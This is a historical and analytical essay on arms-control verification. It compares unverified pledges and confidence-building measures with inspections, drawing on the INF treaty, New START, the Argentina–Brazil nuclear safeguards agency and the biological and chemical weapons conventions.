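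In late 1983, the Pentagon asked Sandia National Laboratory for ways to monitor factory gates. By 1986 Sandia's engineers were working on specific designs, and they built a full-scale site to test them. This work produced CargoScan, a machine at the gate that X-rayed missiles inside their closed canisters. It measured the second stage, whose dimensions differed between the two missiles, so inspectors could tell which missile was leaving but learn little else. Although American experts explained the equipment to Soviet experts during the negotiations, Soviet officials watched it closely and later complained that its images covered several centimetres more than the agreed area. In March 1990 they let some missiles leave without a scan while the two sides argued about the equipment.

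Gorbachev's decision in July 1987 to give up these missiles worldwide, instead of keeping some in Asia, also meant that narrower inspections would be enough. The ban left no legal missiles among which illegal ones could be hidden, although a total ban can require closer monitoring than a high ceiling. Any flight test or training exercise would be a violation, and a single missile seen in the open would prove cheating. American officials accepted that the Soviet Union might conceal some missiles, but its crews could not have tested them or trained with them openly.

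By November 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on the limits in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but they were still disputing verification, partly because the United States wanted to keep Soviet inspectors out of some of its own sites. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty on 8 December, and it took effect the following June. Within three years the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American.

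Inspectors first checked each side's declared stocks, then watched their destruction and confirmed that bases had closed. Each side could also make up to 185 short-notice visits to declared sites: 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. Up to 30 American inspectors lived next to the Votkinsk plant, and Soviet inspectors lived beside a rocket factory in Utah. The two countries carried out several hundred inspections of all kinds before the inspection period ended in May 2001.

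Coe and Vaynman argue that the treaty became possible once both sides judged that inspections would expose few important secrets. Their evidence explains well why the inspections were so narrow. It explains less well why Moscow agreed to them, since the Politburo overruled Akhromeyev while CargoScan was still being designed. Inspectors might have seen much the same secrets in 1986 as in 1983, but new leaders thought them less important.

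The INF treaty lasted 31 years. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019. Russia then promised not to deploy such missiles in any region where the United States had not done so, but abandoned this moratorium in August 2025. Long after inspections had ended, intelligence gathered from a distance convinced the United States and its allies that Russia had violated the treaty, but it did not make Russia give up the missile.

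### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow attempted a coup, and the Soviet Union began to break up with thousands of short-range, or tactical, nuclear weapons spread across its republics. They included artillery shells, mines and bombs, many small enough to steal. Sokov and Potter report in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* that militants from the Popular Front of Azerbaijan had already tried to seize some. President George H. W. Bush did not think he had time for a negotiation as long as that of the INF treaty, which had taken six years.

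On 27 September 1991 Bush announced that the United States would eliminate all its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons, remove nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines, and cut its stock of nuclear bombs by about two-thirds. Gorbachev made similar promises eight days later. Boris Yeltsin repeated them for Russia in early 1992 and slightly deepened the cut in air-launched weapons. These statements became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. They created no legal obligations and provided for no data exchange or inspection.

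Both sides withdrew weapons quickly. By May 1992 Russia had brought home the tactical weapons stationed in the other former Soviet republics. In July Bush announced that the United States had finished withdrawing its ground-launched and naval tactical weapons from around the world. Destroying the warheads took much longer. The United States had planned to finish by 1998 but took until 2003, mainly for technical and financial reasons. Sokov and Potter estimate that the initiatives removed at least 25,000 weapons, a deeper cut than any treaty has achieved.

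Misunderstandings soon followed because the statements were short and left terms undefined. Both governments had promised to put some naval warheads in "central storage". The United States took this to mean depots far from the ships and aircraft that could use them. Russia took it to mean any depot run by the defence ministry's nuclear weapons department, including some at naval bases. In 2007 the department's head said that Russia no longer kept such weapons on its ships but could put them back if necessary.

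The statements also promised cuts as fractions of stockpiles whose size neither government disclosed. In 2004 Russia said it had cut its tactical weapons by 75 per cent. That would have left 5,500 if the Soviet Union had about 22,000 in 1991, as one authoritative estimate suggests, or 3,000 if it had 12,000, the low end of outside estimates. Russia and NATO exchanged some percentages from 1997, but stopped after the war in Kosovo in 1999.

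In October 2004 a US assistant secretary of state, Stephen Rademaker, voiced concern that Russia had not fully kept its promises. The Russian foreign ministry replied that the initiatives had been a goodwill gesture and that Russia did not consider itself bound by them. Yet Sokov and Potter think Russia completed the promised reductions two or three years later. In 2018 the foreign ministry declared, with little explanation, that the initiatives remained "fully relevant". Russia's statements about the pledges evidently had little connection to how it treated the weapons.

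Outsiders still cannot confirm that Russia kept all its pledges. American officials have continued to question whether it has nuclear warheads for ground-launched missiles, which the pledges ruled out. Russia's newer short-range missiles can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, and some of their bases are near nuclear storage sites. The United States could only ask Moscow for an explanation, because the initiatives, unlike a treaty with inspections, gave it no right to ask to see a particular depot.

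In his reply to Bush, Gorbachev proposed negotiating a binding and verifiable agreement on tactical weapons, but the United States was not ready to start talks, and within three months the Soviet Union had dissolved. The United States had also already obtained the withdrawal it most wanted. A treaty would have been hard to verify, because inspectors would have had to count small warheads inside guarded depots, whereas the INF treaty had dealt with large missiles. The Obama administration raised the subject again after 2010, but Russia wanted the United States to remove its remaining nuclear bombs from Europe first.

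This history partly supports the claim that pledges relieve the pressure for a treaty. A government that already has most of what it wants has less reason to spend years negotiating inspections. However, if Bush had insisted on a treaty in September 1991, the Soviet Union would have dissolved before the two sides could agree on a text. The United States could have taken up Gorbachev's offer of talks as well as accepting the pledges, but it chose not to. Yeltsin's government might have continued those talks.

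Speed was therefore an advantage of the initiatives, and they lasted better than their legal status would suggest. When relations worsened, the two countries did not rebuild the warheads they had dismantled. Sokov and Potter conclude that changes in the political climate did not affect the reductions. That may be right, but it rests partly on Russian statements that no outsider could check.

The initiatives were also relatively easy promises to make. Nuclear artillery had lost much of its purpose as Soviet troops left eastern Europe, and the American Joint Chiefs of Staff had suggested going further than Bush did, by eliminating all tactical naval weapons. Under the INF treaty, by contrast, both sides destroyed missiles they had only recently built and deployed at great expense. Neither government would have been likely to give those up on the other's word. The two cases suggest that an unverified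 pledge can produce large cuts when armed forces no longer want the weapons, but that cutting weapons they still value requires inspection. The choice between inspections and a pledge therefore explains only part of the results.

### From START to New START

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in July 1991, extended the INF treaty's methods to long-range weapons. It limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, and required detailed data exchanges and a dozen kinds of inspection. Both sides reached the limits by the end of 2001.

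In November 2001, President George W. Bush followed the model of the 1991 initiatives and proposed to Putin that each side cut its arsenal by about two-thirds without a formal agreement. Putin was willing to match the cuts but wanted them in a treaty. The two countries signed the Moscow Treaty in 2002, which was very short and had no verification of its own. In 2013, Barack Obama proposed a joint declaration lowering the limits by a third, but Russia would not consider further cuts unless the talks also covered missile defence and long-range conventional weapons.

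New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, allowed each side no more than 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Satellites could find the missiles, but counting the warheads on them required inspectors. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the host first stated how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile, and the host opened it with the warheads covered so that the inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

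A few such checks can deter large-scale cheating. Suppose a state had secretly added warheads to one-fifth of its missiles, and inspectors checked ten missiles at random in a year. The chance that all ten would be unaltered is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, so the inspectors would have about an 89 per cent chance of finding a violation. If the state had altered only one missile in a hundred, their chance would be about 10 per cent, but such a small addition would hardly affect the military balance.

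The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications under New START. They stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, after its invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying Russia could not admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026).

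Russia was legally bound to admit inspectors under New START, but the United States could not enforce that obligation. It formally found Russia in violation, and after Russia suspended its participation, it withheld its own data and notifications in response. Both governments said they would keep to the numerical limits, so for its last three years the treaty worked much like a pair of voluntary pledges.

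Doubts about compliance grew after the two sides stopped sharing information. In the last full exchange of figures, in September 2022, Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit, and the United States declared 1,420. The State Department later reported that Russia might have exceeded the limit by a small number during parts of 2024. With inspections and data exchanges, American officials could have said much more confidently whether it had.

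### After February 2026

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump said the offer sounded like a good idea, according to the Bulgarian broadcaster Eurocom, but he never formally replied. Ifft and Goodby (2025) described Washington's signals that December as mixed, because officials seemed to be preparing for larger nuclear forces while Trump talked of wanting fewer weapons.

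New START expired on 5 February 2026. The evening before, the Russian foreign ministry said it assumed neither side was still bound by the treaty or by matching declarations, and that both were "fundamentally free to choose their next steps" (WSOC-TV's *The last US-Russia nuclear pact expires*). Thomas DiNanno, the American official who accused China of a secret nuclear test that week, said extending the treaty would not have benefited the United States even if the law had allowed it. Trump called it a "bad deal" and said he wanted a modernised treaty, Fox News reported in *No limits, no inspections*.

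*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports from the time that the two sides had made a handshake agreement to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. Neither government publicly confirmed such an agreement. In July, according to Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), Russia's envoy in Geneva said the treaty had ended because the United States wanted to keep the option of rapidly expanding its deployed forces. When the six months ended in August, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. Either country may still be keeping to the treaty's limits, but they have announced no joint limit to replace it.

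Each side can still watch the other with satellites, radar and intelligence. These can reveal new silos, submarines and bombers, so a large build-up of launchers would be hard to hide, but they are much less useful for counting warheads. An American submarine with 20 Trident missiles would carry 80 warheads if each missile had four and 160 if each had eight, and satellite images would not show the difference. Both countries have spare warheads in storage and missiles with room for more. Experts think each could deploy hundreds more warheads within a couple of years, according to Geo News' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires*.

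New START also barred each side from interfering with the satellites that monitored compliance or hiding weapons from them, and these bans expired with the treaty. Some confidence-building measures remain. A 1988 agreement to give advance notice of ballistic missile launches did not depend on New START, and Russia said in 2023 that it would keep giving notice. On the day New START expired, the two countries also agreed to restore high-level contacts between their armed forces, which had stopped in 2021. These contacts may help prevent an accident, but they do not allow either country to check how many warheads the other's missiles carry.

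Parallel pledges would again be the fastest way for the two governments to restore a limit. A pledge to keep no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers would be fairly easy to monitor, as the SALT limits were. A pledge to stay at 1,550 warheads would depend much more on trust, because each side would have to estimate how many warheads the other had loaded. Exchanging data would give each side figures to compare with its own intelligence, but only inspections could confirm the number on a particular missile.

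The main political obstacle is China. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in February that real arms control was impossible without it. China has roughly 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, and it wants those two to make large cuts first (Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*). It has also never accepted nuclear inspections like those American and Soviet officers began in 1988, so a three-way treaty would have to settle questions of access that took Washington and Moscow decades to resolve.

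Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no date and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Xi also suggested regular high-level exchanges and a way for the three to communicate in a crisis. Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply.

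## Argentina and Brazil: from reciprocal visits to full safeguards

In the late 1970s Argentina and Brazil were both secretly learning to enrich uranium, and neither allowed foreign inspectors to see the work. Generals governed both countries, and each army had plans for a war against the other. By March 1994 the two countries had opened all their nuclear material to inspection by a joint agency and by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Confidence-building measures, including technical exchanges, declarations and presidential visits, came first and appear to have led to verification. But civilian government, economic collapse and American pressure came in the same years and may also have contributed.

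### Two secret programmes

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, which sustains a chain reaction, from 0.7 per cent in natural uranium to 3–5 per cent for most power stations or about 90 per cent for a bomb. Argentina and Brazil had stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and resisted the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, because they thought the treaties would make the lead of the established nuclear powers permanent. They accepted IAEA safeguards (bookkeeping checks and inspections to confirm peaceful use) at particular plants but refused "full-scope" safeguards on all their nuclear activities.

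Argentina and Brazil's worst quarrel was over water, as Brazil was building the Itaipu dam on the Paraná River a few kilometres upstream of Argentina. Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler (2015), in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation*, questioned retired officials from both countries about newly released documents and found four failed attempts between 1967 and 1979 to draft a nuclear agreement. The two countries' nuclear agencies got on better than their governments. Dunlap (2021), in *Rethinking Nuclear Cooperation in Argentina's and Brazil's Competition for Prestige, 1972–1980*, finds that agency officials made unexpected progress towards technical cooperation during these supposedly hostile years.

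The two governments settled the dam dispute in October 1979. In May 1980 João Figueiredo became the first Brazilian president to visit Argentina since 1935, and he signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with Jorge Videla, the head of the Argentine junta. The agreement was a treaty, but it set no limits and provided for no inspections.

Both countries kept their enrichment programmes secret. In November 1983 Argentina announced that it could enrich uranium at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia, after telling Figueiredo in a personal letter. Brazilian officials were surprised and stepped up their own enrichment work. They were not very alarmed, because a diplomat at their embassy in Buenos Aires had studied the plant's electricity supply and concluded that it could not power enough compressors for large-scale production.

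### Declarations and guided tours

In May 1984 a Brazilian diplomat, Roberto Abdenur, unofficially proposed that Brazil and Argentina jointly renounce nuclear explosions. Argentina's new civilian president, Raúl Alfonsín, was willing, but Abdenur's ministry could not win over the rest of the Brazilian government. In early 1985 Alfonsín proposed mutual inspections, but Brazil declined. Its navy, air force and nuclear commission each had a secret programme to protect. Luiz Augusto Castro Neves, who worked on nuclear policy in Brazil's National Security Council, recalled that everyone favoured safeguards on someone else's programme.

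Alfonsín met José Sarney, Brazil's first civilian president in two decades, at Foz do Iguaçu in November 1985. In September Brazil's army minister had publicly supported building nuclear weapons, and in October Argentina had reported two flights by a Brazilian military aircraft over Pilcaniyeu. Alfonsín nonetheless toured the Itaipu dam with Sarney to show that the old dispute was over. They declared that their nuclear programmes were purely peaceful. Argentina wanted the text to mention "bilateral safeguards", but Brazil would agree only to a joint working group.

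In August 1986 the newspaper Folha de São Paulo reported that the Brazilian air force had drilled deep shafts at Cachimbo, in the Amazon, apparently for nuclear tests. Brazil told Argentina in an unofficial note that the shafts were for nuclear waste. Argentine officials had doubts but did not press the matter.

Sarney toured Pilcaniyeu in July 1987. That September he sent an envoy to tell Alfonsín, before any public announcement, that Brazil could enrich uranium too. In April 1988 Alfonsín toured the Brazilian navy's enrichment plant at Aramar, near São Paulo, and the presidents turned the working group into a permanent committee. In November Sarney visited Ezeiza, where Argentina was building a plant to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel.

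| Step | What the neighbour could see | Could the host refuse? | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation agreement (1980) | Whatever the two agencies chose to exchange | Yes | Treaty, but with no limits on weapons |
| Foz do Iguaçu declaration (1985) | Whatever officials told the working group | Yes | Political pledge |
| Presidential visits (1987–88) | A guided tour of three sensitive plants | Yes | Courtesy |
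| Common nuclear policy (1990) | Records of nuclear material, and the first reciprocal inspections | Only by going back on a public pledge | Political pledge |
| Bilateral agreement (1991) | All nuclear material, through joint inspectors | No | Treaty |
| Four-party agreement (1991) | The same, with IAEA inspectors as well | No | Treaty, in force from March 1994 |

### A joint inspectorate

Carlos Menem succeeded Alfonsín in 1989, and Fernando Collor succeeded Sarney in March 1990. That November they issued a joint declaration. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Agreement on Cooperation for the Development and Application of the Peaceful Uses*, it created a common accounting system, began reciprocal inspections and opened talks with the IAEA. In July 1991 their foreign ministers signed a treaty in Guadalajara, Mexico, that banned any nuclear explosive device, including "peaceful"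 ones, and established the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).

ABACC has a small permanent staff in Rio de Janeiro and borrows most of its inspectors from the two countries' nuclear bodies. Each country's experts inspect the other's plants. They work for ABACC during a visit and must not disclose industrial secrets. Since the four-party agreement took effect, the IAEA has inspected the same plants and drawn its own conclusions, so the two countries cannot simply agree to overlook each other's violations.

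Much of the inspectors' work is accounting for nuclear material. Suppose an enrichment plant takes in 10,000 kg of natural uranium, containing 71 kg (0.71 per cent) of uranium-235. It produces 1,108 kg of uranium enriched to 4 per cent, which contains about 44.3 kg of uranium-235. The remaining 8,892 kg, at 0.3 per cent, contains the other 26.7 kg. Inspectors can weigh and sample the natural, enriched and leftover uranium without seeing any of the machines. If the operator had removed 100 kg of the enriched uranium, they would find 100 kg of uranium missing, including 4 kg of uranium-235.

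An enrichment plant's uranium accounts would still balance if the operator fed in undeclared uranium and removed the enriched product. Inspectors therefore also look for unexpected pipes, and they wipe surfaces to collect traces of highly enriched uranium. They need to enter the plant to do this, and they might see how the centrifuges work. These machines spin uranium gas at high speed to separate the lighter uranium-235, and countries that build good ones guard the designs closely.

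When Brazil built a commercial enrichment plant at Resende in the early 2000s, it refused to show inspectors the centrifuges, citing the risk of industrial espionage, according to Spektor (2015), in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina*. After a dispute in 2004, the IAEA accepted an arrangement that let inspectors see the pipes and valves while panels hid the centrifuges. This was sensible because the pipes are more useful to inspectors than the centrifuges, which are more useful to competitors. Brazil may also have had something embarrassing to hide, since Mallea and colleagues report that its secret programme had obtained centrifuge parts and blueprints in Europe.

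Argentina and Brazil had created ABACC partly to avoid the global treaties, but they soon joined them. Both became full parties to the Treaty of Tlatelolco in 1994, after an amendment they proposed with Chile gave the IAEA sole authority to conduct special inspections. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. The four-party agreement met the requirements of both treaties, as the IAEA (1999) confirmed, so neither country needed a new inspection system.

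### What the visits changed

The visits opened sites to outsiders for the first time and gave officials a reason to keep meeting. Adolfo Saracho, who ran nuclear affairs at the Argentine foreign ministry, said that ABACC began to take shape in the working group. Roberto Ornstein of Argentina's nuclear commission recalled that the same diplomats and technicians continued the work when Menem replaced Alfonsín, although Menem changed much else.

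Rex Nazareth, the head of Brazil's nuclear commission, also expected the visits to matter, though he opposed them. He advised Sarney not to invite Alfonsín to the enrichment plant because he feared that the invitation would lead to demands for more openness. Two years later Brazil accepted inspections. Nazareth's warning is better evidence of the visits' effect than the later recollections of people who were proud of the result, because he gave it before anyone knew the outcome.

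It is harder to show that the visits changed what either government believed about the other. Brazil had judged Pilcaniyeu too small to be dangerous well before Sarney saw it. Argentina had proposed mutual inspections two years before the first tour, and Brazil had still not agreed to them when Sarney left office. The tours also missed much. Spektor notes that Brazil kept denying the purpose of the Cachimbo site until 1990. That September, Collor had a shaft there sealed in front of the press, and his science minister revealed that the armed forces had given him a 50-page plan for a nuclear weapons programme.

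Two military presidents signed the 1980 agreement, so civilian rule cannot explain how cooperation began, though it does help explain why cooperation deepened. Alfonsín and Sarney both wanted more control over their armed forces, and a president who brings a foreign leader into a secret plant shows his officers that he is in charge. Sarney was in the weaker position, because he had not been directly elected and the Brazilian army, unlike Argentina's, had not just lost a war. Collor, who had won a direct election, agreed to inspections within eight months of taking office.

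Economic crisis gave both governments a reason to spend less on nuclear technology, and their finance ministries worried that foreign suspicion of the programmes was discouraging investment. The crisis explains the cuts better than it explains ABACC, since a government can shrink a programme without inviting its neighbour to inspect it. But Menem and Collor had both promised to end high inflation and wanted foreign capital, so they had more to gain from reassuring other countries.

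Outside pressure both hindered and encouraged the move to safeguards. In 1978 the US Congress restricted nuclear exports to countries that refused full-scope safeguards, and both governments responded by speeding up their own enrichment work. The pressure also gave them a common grievance. An American congressman, Paul Findley, had suggested mutual inspections in 1977. Brazil's foreign ministry dismissed the idea at once, but Argentine officials kept returning to it. By 1990 West Germany, which supplied reactors to both countries, had announced that it would require full-scope safeguards from its customers, making it harder for the two governments to keep refusing them. That probably explains the timing of the final agreements better than the visits do.

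The University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012) concluded that the two countries had never been nuclear rivals, which is the most serious challenge to the textbook version. Spektor found no sign that leaders on either side seriously feared a bomb from the other. Some people in Brazil did want one. Castro Neves described a proposal by the air force minister to explode a device on the eve of the handover to civilian rule in March 1985, using enriched uranium bought from China. According to the same document, Brazil lacked the technical means, and Figueiredo reportedly called the idea madness.

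The retired officials had an interest in making the story sound smooth, so their accounts call for some caution. Mallea and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that the documents show a more difficult relationship. Tancredo Neves, who was elected president of Brazil in 1985 but died before taking office, asked Nazareth whether Brazil could react if Argentina did "something unacceptable". Still, suspicion of this kind is far from an arms race, and the archives contain little evidence of anything worse.

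If Argentina and Brazil had little fear of each other, their visits had less distrust to overcome than similar visits between Washington and Moscow would have had. But low fear also makes it harder to explain why the two countries needed such thorough inspections. They probably wanted to reassure other countries. Ornstein said that Argentina hoped an agreement with Brazil would do this without full-scope IAEA safeguards. In the end Argentina had to accept those safeguards as well, but through an agency that it helped to run. South Africa, which was also giving up its isolation in 1991, joined the NPT and dealt with the IAEA directly. The years of bilateral contact probably explain why Argentina and Brazil used a shared agency instead, even if they would have had to accept inspectors anyway.

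### The Additional Protocol and the submarine

The arrangements have survived doubts about Brazil's intentions, and Brazil has neither left ABACC nor built a bomb. Lula criticised the NPT during his 2002 presidential campaign, and his vice-president later praised the value of a nuclear deterrent. According to a 2009 American embassy cable, Argentine officials had considered what to do if Brazil left ABACC or built a bomb. They said Argentina would demonstrate its own abilities peacefully, for instance with a nuclear-powered icebreaker.

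ABACC mainly checks material that the two governments have declared. The IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol after discovering Iraq's hidden nuclear programme, to give inspectors more information and access to look for undeclared work. Brazil has long refused to sign the protocol, arguing that it is too intrusive and that the nuclear powers should disarm first. Brazil has had less reason to sign since 2011, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that coordinate controls on nuclear exports, accepted the four-party agreement as a provisional alternative to the protocol for sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology.

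Brazil also plans a nuclear-powered submarine armed with conventional torpedoes. The four-party agreement allows "special procedures" for naval fuel, because inspectors can hardly check the reactor of a submarine hidden at sea. These procedures have to show that all the fuel is accounted for, without revealing how the reactor works. Brazil opened talks on them with the IAEA in 2022. In March 2026 the talks had no end date, according to Correio Braziliense's *Brasil não pode abrir mão de submarino nuclear nem ceder à pressão* (2026). Some IAEA officials see the Additional Protocol as a way to settle the matter, but Admiral Alexandre Rabello de Faria, who runs the navy's nuclear programme, opposes signing it.

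Lula defended the submarine on a visit to Aramar during his 2026 re-election campaign and complained that budget cuts were delaying it, as RTP's *Lula da Silva defende enriquecimento de urânio no Brasil para fins pacíficos* reported. The navy does not expect to launch it until 2037, thirteen years later than first planned. The inspectors will need an answer sooner, because the navy wants a prototype of the reactor running on land by about 2031.

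## Biological and chemical weapons: one ban without inspectors, one with

Inspectors in Argentina and Brazil can weigh uranium and compare the result with the operator's records. Chemical weapons inspectors make similar checks, but governments have never agreed on an equivalent for biological weapons. Both bans grew out of the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibited the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war but let states make and store them and provided for no inspection. Many governments joined on condition that they could retaliate in kind, so in practice they had promised only not to use the weapons first.

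Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968, because armies still valued chemical weapons and a ban on them looked distant. In November 1969 President Nixon unilaterally renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stock. The Soviet Union had wanted to deal with both kinds of weapon together but accepted a separate treaty in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in April 1972.

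### A ban that nobody could check

The BWC took effect in March 1975 and now has 189 parties. They must never develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons, and must destroy any they have or divert them to peaceful purposes, according to a United Nations summary (2025). A party that suspects another has no right to send inspectors, but it can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

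Neither superpower pressed for inspectors in the early 1970s. The Soviet Union opposed foreign inspection in general, and American officials thought biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a low chance of detection is enough to deter cheating when a state has little to gain from it.

The Soviet Union was one of the Biological Weapons Convention's three official custodians, yet it expanded a secret weapons programme soon after signing, evidently because its leaders thought they had more to gain that way. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also did ordinary medical research, and the programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat. The United States doubted this but could not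 send inspectors to check. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

Satellites and spies had therefore raised suspicions without revealing how large the programme was. Inspectors might not have done much better. American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, after their hosts had had time to prepare. The experts left convinced they had seen a weapons programme, but they had no proof that would have persuaded a sceptic. In 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on reciprocal visits to non-military sites and planned to extend them to military ones. The visits stopped within a few years because the governments could not agree on access to the military sites. In Argentina and Brazil, presidential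 tours had preceded inspections, but neither country had a weapons programme on this scale to hide.

### The annual declarations

In 1986, with the dispute over Sverdlovsk unresolved, the parties agreed to exchange information every year, and they expanded the exchange in 1991. Each state's return covers its high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual disease outbreaks, relevant laws and vaccine plants, as well as any offensive or defensive programmes since 1946. These returns are the least demanding kind of confidence-building measure (CBM), because each state writes its own, nobody has a right to check it, and a state that sends nothing faces no penalty.

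Fewer than a third of the parties sent returns in the late 1980s, and participation passed half only in the early 2020s. About a hundred states now send a return each year. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence-building measures*, list other weaknesses: doubts about whether the returns are complete and accurate, very little analysis of them, and restricted access. The public can read a return only if the state that sent it agrees, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *CBM Report Submissions*. The unit is a secretariat of a few people in Geneva, and the parties have not asked it to judge what the returns contain.

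Even a complete set of returns would be hard to check. The BWC sets no permitted number of laboratories or vaccine plants, so a return can mislead even if every entry is true. Whether the treaty allows the work depends on its purpose, which an address and a list of activities do not reveal.

The Soviet Union began sending returns in 1987 but left out its weapons programme. Russia's 1992 return admitted past offensive work but gave few details, and American officials have complained about the gaps ever since. The State Department's 2025 compliance report raised concerns about research in Russia, North Korea and Iran, and repeated a complaint about what China had failed to disclose, according to The Washington Times (2025).

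### The failed protocol

The conference that extended the declarations in 1991 also asked a group of experts to study verification. They examined 21 measures, from satellite surveillance to on-site inspection, and reported in 1993 that none would be enough alone but some combinations could help. In 1995 a body called the Ad Hoc Group began negotiating a legally binding protocol. By the spring of 2001 its chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a complete compromise text of about 200 pages. It provided for compulsory declarations, visits to declared sites, investigations of suspected violations and a new organisation to run them.

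Daley notes that the talks ran into disputes over commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls. American drug companies feared that visitors would learn their production methods, which can be worth more than the plant itself. Pfizer had received Russian visitors under the 1992 arrangement, and the experience hardened the industry's opposition.

The American government also wanted to protect its biodefence research. A state that studies how it might be attacked does not want to reveal which threats it cannot yet counter, but keeping defensive work secret makes it look offensive. In September 2001 The New York Times reported that the United States had been running several secret biodefence projects, which it had left out of its annual declarations.

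Iran, China, India, Pakistan and others argued that states accepting verification should be free to buy biological equipment for peaceful use. They wanted to end the export controls of the Australia Group, an informal club of exporting countries, but Western governments would not give them up.

The United States rejected the text in July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not catch determined cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk. Both objections could be true, because visits restricted enough to satisfy companies like Pfizer were unlikely to uncover a secret weapons programme like Biopreparat. The Ad Hoc Group worked by consensus, so it could not continue without the United States. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), from the analyst Richard Guthrie's series of reports on the BWC talks, notes that a number of delegates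 had wanted to carry on and that only the consensus rule prevented them.

The technology and the industry around it were probably a more lasting obstacle to the protocol than George W. Bush, who had taken office that January and whose administration disliked several other arms control treaties. Clinton's officials had also been wary of routine visits, and in 2009 the Obama administration announced that it would not reopen the negotiations because it did not believe a protocol could verify compliance. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, reports that some specialists increasingly share that doubt. Even so, the protocol might have survived under a different president. The technology and industry did not make rejection inevitable, since European governments with large drug industries were ready to work from Tóth's text.

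### Preparation or substitute?

The 2001 text would have made several of the voluntary declarations compulsory, including those on biodefence programmes, high-containment laboratories and vaccine plants, so the CBMs did partly prepare the way for verification. But they gave states no practice in receiving inspectors, and most states had no practice even in filling in the forms. Seismologists had learned from their trials what to improve in the test-ban network, but hardly anyone analysed the BWC returns, so states could learn little from them.

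The evidence that the CBMs served as a substitute comes mostly from after 2001. In 2009 the American under secretary of state Ellen Tauscher told the parties in Geneva that Washington would not revive the protocol, and urged more of them to submit their annual CBM returns. This is how a government resisting a treaty would act if light measures relieve the pressure for one. But the United States had already rejected the protocol for other reasons, and there is no sign that it would have accepted inspections without the CBMs. The parties negotiated on verification for ten years despite the CBMs, which made the absence of verification easier to tolerate once those negotiations had failed.

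### Rehearsing chemical inspections

The BWC also obliged its parties to keep negotiating on chemical weapons, and those negotiations took another twenty years. In 1984 the United States proposed short-notice inspections of almost any suspect site, much like the "anytime, anywhere" inspections it had wanted for missiles. The Soviet Union objected until August 1987, when it accepted the principle. The United States then began to worry about its own secret sites, and in 1991 it proposed letting host countries restrict inspectors' access.

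By then the two countries had started showing each other their weapons. In October 1987 the Soviet Union invited foreign diplomats to its chemical weapons site at Shikhany, on the Volga, and the next month Soviet officials visited an American depot in Utah. In September 1989, in Wyoming, the two governments agreed to exchange data on their stocks and to visit each other's storage and production sites. The Soviet Union said it had about 40,000 tonnes. A 1990 agreement would have cut each side's stock to 5,000 tonnes, but it never took effect.

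In 1991 and 1992 a Soviet chemist, Vil Mirzayanov, disclosed that his institute had been secretly developing a new class of nerve agents, later known as Novichok, while the two governments were exchanging data. The visits and data had built enough confidence for negotiations to continue, but some of that confidence was misplaced because the exchange had not revealed this work.

More than a dozen other governments held trial inspections at their own chemical plants, and Britain rehearsed short-notice inspections at its own military bases. The British exercises suggested that a host could admit inspectors to a very sensitive building and still protect most of its secrets if the two sides negotiated access to each room. The treaty adopted this approach, which became known as managed access. The American chemical industry took part in the trials and supported the treaty, whereas drug companies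 later opposed the BWC protocol.

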